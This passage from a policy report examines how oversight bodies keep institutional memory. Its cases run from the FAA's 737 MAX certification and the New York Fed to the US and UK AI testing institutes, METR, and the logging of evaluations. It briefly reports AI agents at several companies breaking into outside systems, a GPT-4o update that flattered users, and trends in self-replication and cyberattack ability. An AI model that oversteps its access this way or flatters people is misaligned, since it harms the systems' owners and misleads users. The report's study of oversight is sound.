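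The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate in this way, because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated that too. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Those employees also had to try to settle questions inside their own unit before taking them to FAA engineers.

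The FAA therefore kept its mandate, but its records fell behind changes to the aircraft, and it gave up direct scrutiny of MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA had followed its rule on changed products, but the rule worked only for separate changes and did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects. AI assessors would have the same problem if they examined only a developer's list of changes since the last version. The reviewers wanted the FAA to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft and to reject any description of a function that was scattered across several documents. An AI oversight body could similarly require one current description of each system and treat a change as unapproved until the developer had added it to that description.

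Better records might not have been enough, though. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), prepared by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gave several other explanations, including production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment" (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. When a company hides a change, a regulator's memory of the earlier version helps only if the regulator can inspect the new one. These explanations overlap, since a company can more easily mislead a regulator that has few engineers and scattered files.

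One of the faulty assumptions came partly from the FAA's institutional memory. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only about one degree. The four-second figure followed FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The three-second figure went back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The reviewers found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times. This seems similar to what happens in March's simulation, where an organisation that stops questioning its official beliefs falls behind a changing world.

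The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but they knew about the crashes, and FAA engineers in 2016 would have had the same guidance on pilot reaction times as Boeing.

The case also does not show that amended approvals and delegation are generally unsafe. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, pointed out that the FAA's certification process had played a major part in an excellent safety record. Worldwide, there had been about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and only one passenger had died on a US airline in more than ten years. To learn how dangerous out-of-date safety documents are, researchers would also have to look for them in the files of aircraft that have never crashed.

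The review also offers some support for one-off assessments. Its FAA members had not worked on the MAX's certification, and the whole team met in person for only four weeks between May and September 2019, yet the team reconstructed much of what had gone wrong. It had a narrow question, cooperation from Boeing and the FAA, and two weeks with Boeing's documents. It could do less where records were missing. For example, people told the team that the authorities had agreed to leave a safety assessment out of a certification plan, but the team could find no separate record of the agreement.

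### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks and has stationed examiners in their offices. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, hired David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine how it supervised them. Beim's report was confidential at first. *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams, says Beim found that managers made decisions by consensus and weakened findings through layers of vetting, and that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. He also found that a number of people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference".

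Some of this sounds like familiarity. Examiners based at a bank depended on good relations with its staff to get their work done, and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*. But people also gave Beim other explanations. CU Times' *Fed to blame for 2008 financial crisis* (2014) quotes a passage about how much examiners needed senior managers' support when a bank complained, and how demoralising it was when that support seemed to be missing. Some interviewees attributed the deference to a lack of seniority and training. Rotation could make that worse, because a newly arrived examiner is more likely to feel unsure when a bank's executives push back.

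One supervisor told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is a single remark, and the supervisor may have used "capture" loosely, but three weeks is too short for long acquaintance with the banks to be the cause. New examiners more likely learned from their colleagues how the office treated banks. If so, replacing individual examiners would change little, because each newcomer would learn the same habits.

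Carmen Segarra's experience suggests the same thing. The New York Fed hired her as an examiner in 2011, two years after Beim's report, and assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and dismissed her in 2012, after seven months, because she refused. The New York Fed said it dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit before trial, so no court decided which account was right.

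Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one recording, a senior New York Fed official called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". At a U.S. Senate hearing that November (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator cited the phrase alongside reports that the examination teams at Goldman and JPMorgan did not value expertise. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how supervisors talked in private, but Segarra alone chose what to record, and the recordings don't show how typical the Goldman team was.

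Segarra was new and had no long relationship with Goldman, so she was well placed to take a fresh look at the bank. If her account is right, the problem arose when her superiors would not support her finding. They may have been too close to the bank. Weak management support can therefore go together with familiarity among senior staff, which rotating junior examiners would not address.

US bank regulators have rotation rules that generally move the lead examiner at a large bank to another post within about five years, but these rules don't cover everyone who can weaken a finding. A 2004 law also makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. This addresses the risk that examiners will be lenient in the hope of a job, but not their fear of being overruled.

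Moving examiners also has a drawback, because the supervisor can lose knowledge of the bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of the JPMorgan office that had lost about $6 billion on trades in 2012. The New York Fed had identified risks there and planned examinations, but it never carried them out. It had also lost much of its knowledge of the office when it reorganised its supervisory teams in 2011. Keeping that knowledge might not have prevented the losses, since other priorities had already displaced the examinations.

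An agency could keep drafts to tell whether closeness to a bank or weak management support is softening its examiners' findings. If examiners' first drafts become milder the longer they stay at a bank, familiarity is a likely cause. If the drafts stay firm but the final letters are mild, the weakening happens higher up. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, has resisted keeping such drafts. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reports that, when GAO reviewed the risk of capture there, the OCC replied that early drafts might not contain fully informed conclusions and that keeping extra material made it harder to find what mattered. The second concern is reasonable, and an agency can address it by storing drafts separately from the files its examiners use every day.

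Eight years after Beim's report, GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve's governing board still had not completed a framework for managing risks, including capture, in its supervision of the largest institutions.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The new board had up to 20 members from government and industry, most of whom had other jobs. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, provided support staff and funding. The board completed three reviews. The third, published in 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and Microsoft responded by telling its employees to put security first.

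The board's fourth review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telephone companies and taken data from presidential campaigns. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board and the AI Safety and Security Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by a former adviser to the department, argues that the mass dismissal broke with past practice for such committees. Politics has also disrupted the US government's AI testing centre.

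Some of the evidence probably survived. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, told Axios that there would be notes from interviews (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). But she expected any new members to have to start again, because in her experience only people who had been in the room understood the full context. Her prediction supports the view that records can't fully replace people, though nobody has tested it by giving the notes to a new board. No public account seems to explain who holds the notes now.

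A dismissed member told Axios that the review had been at an early stage, so few findings may have been lost. The member also said that the board had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation. That knowledge could have helped with every later review, and much of it was presumably in the members' and staff's heads.

Troy Edgar, the administration's nominee for deputy secretary of the department, told senators that CISA was now investigating Salt Typhoon and that the board would return "at the right time". MeriTalk reports that Edgar thought CISA had exceeded its authority and the board had been "going in the wrong direction". It is odd to cite CISA's overreach as a reason for replacing the board and then leave the inquiry to CISA alone.

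In May 2025, four senators complained in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025) that the public still had no full explanation of how the intruders had succeeded. That September, Greene (2025) noted in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the order creating the board was still in force but the administration had appointed no new members. Nothing had changed by November 2026, when Rosenzweig (2026) wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the country had never received an independent review of the attack. The board still had its legal mandate but had gone almost two years without members or reviews. In that time there had also been a series of technology failures, including a day-long Microsoft outage, with no board to examine them.

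The dismissals ended the review, but it might have run into trouble anyway. Greene, who led the drafting of the order that created the board and was a member during its last review, says that the board could not force companies to cooperate and that members often had to withdraw from cases because of ties to the companies involved. Greene adds that some telephone companies feared that anything they told CISA while dealing with the intrusion would reach the board. Greene also advises against starting a review before an incident is over, and officials were still warning in 2026 that Salt Typhoon was a threat. ProPublica reported that even with all its members in place, the board never investigated the SolarWinds attack, the Russian operation that had led to its creation.

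Greene also raises a practical problem for any standing body that reviews occasional incidents. Members can return to their jobs between reviews, but the support staff need other work. The transport board's staff use quiet periods to check whether organisations have followed its recommendations and to analyse accident trends. An AI incident board could do the same, so its staff would remember earlier cases when a new one arrived.

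### What might replace the board

Nothing has yet replaced the board's independent reviews, but Congress has several proposals. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, after AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, explains that AI companies currently control most of the investigation and reporting of such incidents, including the scope and length of outsiders' work.

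| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Up to 20, from government and industry | 5, serving five-year terms |
| Appointment | By the director of CISA | By the president, with Senate approval; no more than 3 from one party |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoenas for witnesses |
| Subject | Significant cyber incidents | AI-led attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |

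Investigating near misses would partly correct the bias in case histories. If the board examined attacks that safeguards had narrowly stopped as well as those that succeeded, it could learn which safeguards affected the outcome. It would also employ its own engineers and forensic experts, who could stay when board members left.

A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Another bill addresses telephone companies' security but not the unfinished inquiry. Under that bill, a working group would write voluntary standards within 18 months and review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Without a full account of how Salt Typhoon got in, the group would have to base its recommendations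 on whatever the companies and CISA chose to share.

Creating a board by law would make it harder to abolish, but might not protect its members. Congress had made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency. In the week of January 2025 when the cyber board lost its members, the White House told the privacy board's three Democratic members to resign or face dismissal. It removed them soon afterwards, leaving the board with too few members to act. According to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*, the board had already opened a project on a surveillance law, so its staff or its one remaining member could still publish a report on that work, though not in the board's name. The law creating an AI board could require permanent staff to preserve the evidence and publish an interim report whenever the board can no longer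 finish an investigation.

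## Standing AI oversight bodies: what their records show

The US government's AI testing centre has fared better than the cyber board. It has never closed, and in July 2026 it was still testing new models with some of its long-serving specialists. But it has also had three names and several directors who stayed only briefly, and it has been told to stop publishing. Britain's equivalent has changed its name and director too, yet it has kept publishing a series of results. A standing mandate therefore doesn't guarantee stable people, records or publication. Money, access to models and permission to publish seem to matter at least as much as the mandate.

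### Three names and no permanent head

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models, but it has never had the power to compel developers to do anything. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

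| Date | Event | What it disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves after about a year | People |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI | Priorities |
| April 2026 | The White House removes a new director, Collin Burns, after four days; Chris Fall takes over | People |
| May 2026 | The Department of Commerce takes down web pages about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Public records |
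| June 2026 | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing its evaluations | Publication |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns after three months | People |
| October 2026 | Reports emerge of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | People and reporting lines |
| November 2026 | The centre has no permanent head, and its staff report informally to the White House | Reporting lines |

MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. An oversight body has good reason to worry about a director's ties to a company it tests, but the White House doesn't seem to have applied a general rule. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the centre in April 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*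 reports that he was still there in July 2026, and attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

Fall's departure is harder to interpret. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The department had no successor ready, so Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, took on the centre as well. He was still doing both jobs almost 16 weeks later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

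Leadership turnover seems to have done little harm to the centre's testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research had continued as before. Christiano was also there for two years, through every change of director from Kelly to Fall, so at least one senior person could remember what each director had agreed with the developers.

The centre's testers had little influence. When the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, the centre appears to have tested one of them only days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among officials and business leaders who had influence with the president. A director with several years in the job might have had more influence, but nobody in government was legally required to listen to the director.

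### Tests that outsiders cannot see

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, signed a week earlier, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

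Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses had already learned from them about security flaws in Chinese models. The centre had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

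The pause was not total. Six weeks after the Journal's report, the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what a body can do with its old results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps. That figure means little alone. The same simulation had stopped GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, at step 11, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

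The assessment also placed Kimi K3 on a scale built from earlier tests. A gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the other models' because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, the centre could compare models tested under different directors because it had kept the results and the method.

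The published series has become narrower, however. CAISI's November 2025 test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyberattacks, while the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyberattacks. The narrower scope may be unrelated to the pause, because the K3 test was preliminary and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped reporting how much Chinese models repeat propaganda or censor their answers, although the administration's AI plan had asked it to study this.

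An oversight body can preserve its institutional memory without publishing. If the centre keeps its logs, its staff can still compare next year's models with this year's. But outsiders can't check those comparisons, and they couldn't continue them if the centre lost its staff. Anyone can use the methods that NIST published before the pause, including those in a paper on the statistics of testing language models, whatever happens to the centre.

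The terms of the testing are also hard to find. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a later change in results comes from a change in the models or in what the government agreed to test.

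### Staff who answer to the White House

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House followed months of shared control of the centre. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. The three officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Department of Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

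The centre played a small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable, which gives that explanation some support. Some people told ABC News that moving closer to the president could also bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Both could happen, since a body may gain influence over decisions by giving up some control over what it reports.

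Two former officials say the new reporting arrangement is informal. If a test result changes after a conversation with a White House office, the file may therefore contain only the final version, and neither Congress nor a new director could easily reconstruct what happened.

Some members of Congress want to write the centre into law through the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also raise its yearly funding to $20 million. Legal status might help the centre recruit, but all its troubles so far came while its mandate stayed in force. A law would address those troubles only if it also specified how long a director serves, who can remove the director and which results the centre must publish.

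### Britain's series of tests

UK AISI began testing leading AI systems in November 2023 and had examined more than 30 by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from those two years. Later publications extend the series into 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
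| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Eleven simplified steps towards an AI system copying itself | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to find a jailbreak that works on many requests about biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (another system, six months later) |
| Lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones in cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

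A single test in 2025 could have established any of that year's figures, but not how fast they were changing, which a government needs to know when deciding how soon to prepare. UK AISI passes its findings on cyber risk to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses.

The long series doesn't prove that the same people had to run it. Some of the models in it date from 2022 and early 2023, before the institute began testing, so its staff must have tested them later. A new team could do the same if developers kept old models available. Old safeguards are probably harder to test, because they include filters and monitoring software outside the model, and developers have little reason to keep outdated versions running.

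The jailbreak comparison is easier to interpret because one institute ran both tests. Its testers had six more months of practice by the second test, so the extra time they needed is more likely due to better safeguards than to weaker testing. But the institute presents its report as a picture of general trends, not a comparison of developers, and it doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies. Readers therefore can't use the figures to check whether any one company fixed a fault.

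### How the trend changed

UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models tested soon afterwards, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

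Part of the revision may come from a different starting point. The February estimate begins in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step, while the trends published in 2025 go back to 2023. The newer figure doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, support the estimate with a separate set of software tasks, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months. However, UK AISI borrowed METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect both results.

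Repeated testing also detected a change in a model whose name had stayed the same. UK AISI had already reported on Mythos Preview when it received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare new results with old ones. It acknowledges that this understates what current models can do. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that models would probably keep improving beyond that. But if it removed the limit from the shorter tasks, the newest models would solve so many that it couldn't calculate a time horizon.

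The tests are becoming too easy, even with the limit. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest about 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. UK AISI is building harder tasks, but it still needs the old ones for historical comparisons, and it used 70 of its 96 tasks for that purpose in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, a lag of four months. The lag was nearly seven months on the simulated attacks, but UK AISI treats that figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than tasks. The earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't fully verify that the lag has narrowed.

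### Why the British series continued

Britain's institute has also had disruptions. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to security. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director that September. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) mentions having joined only a few months earlier. A new name and a new director are therefore not enough to explain the gaps in the US centre's published record.

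Money is a plausible part of the explanation. ABC News puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer reports that the US centre also gets about $5 million a year from a government technology loan, and that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A larger team can lose several people and still have someone who knows how to run last year's tests.

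According to Transformer, the safety documents that developers published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. This may understate the US contribution if the centre reported its findings privately.

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so closeness to political leaders distinguishes the two bodies less clearly than the US debate suggests. The dual role could expose the institute to political pressure too, but the role is public, and the institute has continued to publish. Like the US centre, it has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for early access to their models.

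### METR's repeated reviews

METR has no government mandate, but it has examined some developers' models for longer than either institute has existed. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. It has since examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models many times. In August 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the break-in at Hugging Face.

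METR's most ambitious review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

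METR compared Anthropic's account of its own progress with internal evidence about the company, a check that a one-off assessment of a model can't provide. It is less clear how much METR's past experience of Anthropic helped. A newcomer might have reached the same conclusion from the same data, but no newcomer has been given it. METR's main advantage may have been that Anthropic trusted it enough to provide the data.

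Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy applies in either case. The timing alone doesn't show whether METR's assessment influenced the disclosure.

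Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, though the redaction may also suit Anthropic. Readers can see METR's conclusion but not the best reasons for it. A later evaluator checking whether the acceleration had continued would need to get the redacted data or rely on METR's staff.

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, so unlike the auditors in Gujarat, it has no fee to lose by criticising a client. But developers have given it free access to models and computing credits, and it could lose that access. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report, which is good evidence that it is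 willing to annoy a company it depends on, but we can't tell from this whether it has held back on other occasions.

People also move between these organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, founded METR's parent organisation, overseen Anthropic as a trustee and joined the US centre. People who make these moves bring knowledge to organisations that badly need it, but as a result, overseers often know the people they oversee. An oversight body can keep staff out of decisions about their former employers, though this is easier for an institute with a large staff than for a small nonprofit.

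### Oversight bodies inside the companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold shares in Anthropic, so they gain less than the executives do from a rushed product release. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust's power has no end date but that Anthropic can amend it. Trustees choose their successors and serve one-year terms, which are short for a body that is supposed to take a long view, although trustees can serve again. Two of the original five, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, left within about eight months of being publicly named in September 2023, either to take up other work or to avoid conflicts with it.

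OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among the members. That September, the company made it an independent committee that could delay a model's release. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who had joined the board the month before, became chair. The change made the committee more independent of management, and two of the four original directors stayed, so some members still remembered its first review.

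Directors have other work, however, and rely on employees to tell them what the company's tests have found. David Robinson, one of the most important of those employees at OpenAI, had resigned by early October 2026. Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's successor can still read the published reports, but if a risk that worried the team in one report is missing from the next, the successor may have to ask someone who was there whether OpenAI fixed it or stopped looking for it.

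## Memory kept in records and tools

How much a newcomer can learn without asking a predecessor depends on what the predecessor wrote down and which tools are still available. Good records and tools clearly help an overseer, but there is less evidence that they can replace the people who made them. At least one AI law also lets developers limit the records that auditors keep.

### The handheld computers in Florida

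Florida's restaurant inspectors used to record their findings in pencil on a two-page form with 55 broad categories. In November 2003 the state introduced a handheld computer that broke these down into about 1,000 specific violations, explained each one and could call up past reports. Jin and Lee (2013) studied the effects of this change in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*.

Their method relies on the device's first use being a surprise. A restaurant that has only had paper inspections prepares for another one. When the inspector first arrives with the device, the kitchen is as clean as it would have been for a paper inspection, so any extra violations should come from closer inspection. On later visits the restaurant expects the device, and a fall in violations may mean that it has cleaned up. The inspector may also look less hard in a kitchen that seems cleaner, so the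 fall is an upper limit on how much the restaurant's own efforts improved.

The state handed out the devices district by district in early 2004. Technical faults later sent many inspectors back to paper for a while, which gave Jin and Lee more changes to study. Inspectors don't seem to have saved the device for restaurants with bad records. Jin and Lee compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant across 290,179 inspections. The first use of the device raised the number of violations recorded by 11.3%. Each further use then lowered the count by about 5%, so after two more visits it was roughly back where it had started, though the kitchen was probably cleaner by then.

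Food poisoning data give this some support. An average Florida county had a 4.5% chance of a restaurant-related outbreak in any 15-day period. Going from no devices to full use was associated with a 1.2 percentage point fall in that chance, although this estimate only just passes a lenient statistical test.

The device increased detection only in categories with at least ten specific violations, and the increase was largest in those with 20 or more. This suggests that it reminded inspectors of details they would otherwise have skipped. The study is therefore better evidence for detailed checklists than for access to old reports. It also provides little evidence on whether the device could replace lost experience, because Florida's novices already reported more violations than their colleagues.

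The 11% gain is not far below the 13% to 18% that Jin and Lee attributed to a new inspector's attention in their other study, and Florida achieved it without reassigning inspectors. But new inspectors still found more than returning ones in a period when 89% of inspections used the device, so changing inspectors remained useful even with the checklist. An AI overseer could probably use both checklists and new reviewers.

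### What leaves with the staff

Studies of factories and shops give some idea of how fast organisations lose knowledge. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) examined the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept only about 75% of its production know-how from one month to the next unless new work replenished it. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year. Thompson (2007) revisited the shipyards with more detailed data and estimated a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month, which would leave about 50% to 60% after a year.

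Argote and colleagues found no sign that staff departures caused the loss, perhaps because the yards had standardised much of the work. A study of a US retail chain by Ton and Huckman (2008) is consistent with this explanation. Over four years, stores with higher staff turnover generally had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but higher turnover did no measurable harm in stores whose managers followed the company's procedures closely.

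A newcomer with good instructions could probably do a good job of rerunning a scripted test on an AI system. Instructions are less likely to be enough for investigating an unfamiliar failure, which often takes tacit knowledge that a person can use but can't fully put into words.

Experienced testers of the April 2025 GPT-4o update sensed that something was off but had no measurement to back this up. A test for flattery could have recorded what they noticed, but only after somebody had worked out that flattery was the problem. Until then, the warning depended on people who had talked to many earlier versions and knew what was normal. A newcomer could have read the logs of all those conversations without learning which small difference mattered.

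### A file for comparing versions

To compare this year's system with last year's, an overseer needs much more than last year's report.

| What to keep | Why a successor needs it |
|---|---|
| Test questions and tasks, including superseded ones | To give the new system the same test |
| Exact prompts | To rule out a change in wording as the cause of a change in answers |
| Scoring rules, and any AI model that applied them | To tell worse behaviour from stricter marking |
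| Raw outputs from every run | To rescore old answers and see how much results vary by chance |
| Settings, such as the model version, date, filters, tools and time limits | To reproduce the conditions of the test |
| Reasons for past judgements | To know why someone dismissed an odd result or accepted a risk |
| Access to retired models | To try new tests on old systems |

Overseers should keep the raw outputs of evaluations, even though they take up the most space. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a set of programming problems. They found that a model's score on a single run varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A successor who inherits only a headline score therefore can't tell whether a later rise of three points is a real improvement.

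Small departures from the plan also need recording. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known programming benchmark because of trouble with the test infrastructure. Anyone who repeats the test needs to know which 23 problems were left out.

Shared standards in this area are still new. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, has issued guidance on automated tests, but it doesn't cover red-teaming and refers readers to other sources on the added problems of testing agents. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for what evaluators should disclose. An overseer should keep much more than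 it discloses, because releasing some records would help attackers or compromise the tests.

Retired models are the hardest item to keep, because the developer controls them. An overseer can store its own prompts indefinitely, but not a model it has only accessed over the internet.

### When the test software changes

A test harness is the software that runs tests on an AI model. It gives the model instructions and tools, and records what happens. In January 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, a harness it had built itself, to Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute developed.

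METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new harnesses to see whether the new software affected its estimates of models' time horizons (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Only two models, both from OpenAI, had a statistically significant difference in scores. For a 50% chance of success, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old harness to 6.0 in the new one, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR thinks the old harness's prompts and set-up slightly improved the two models' performance.

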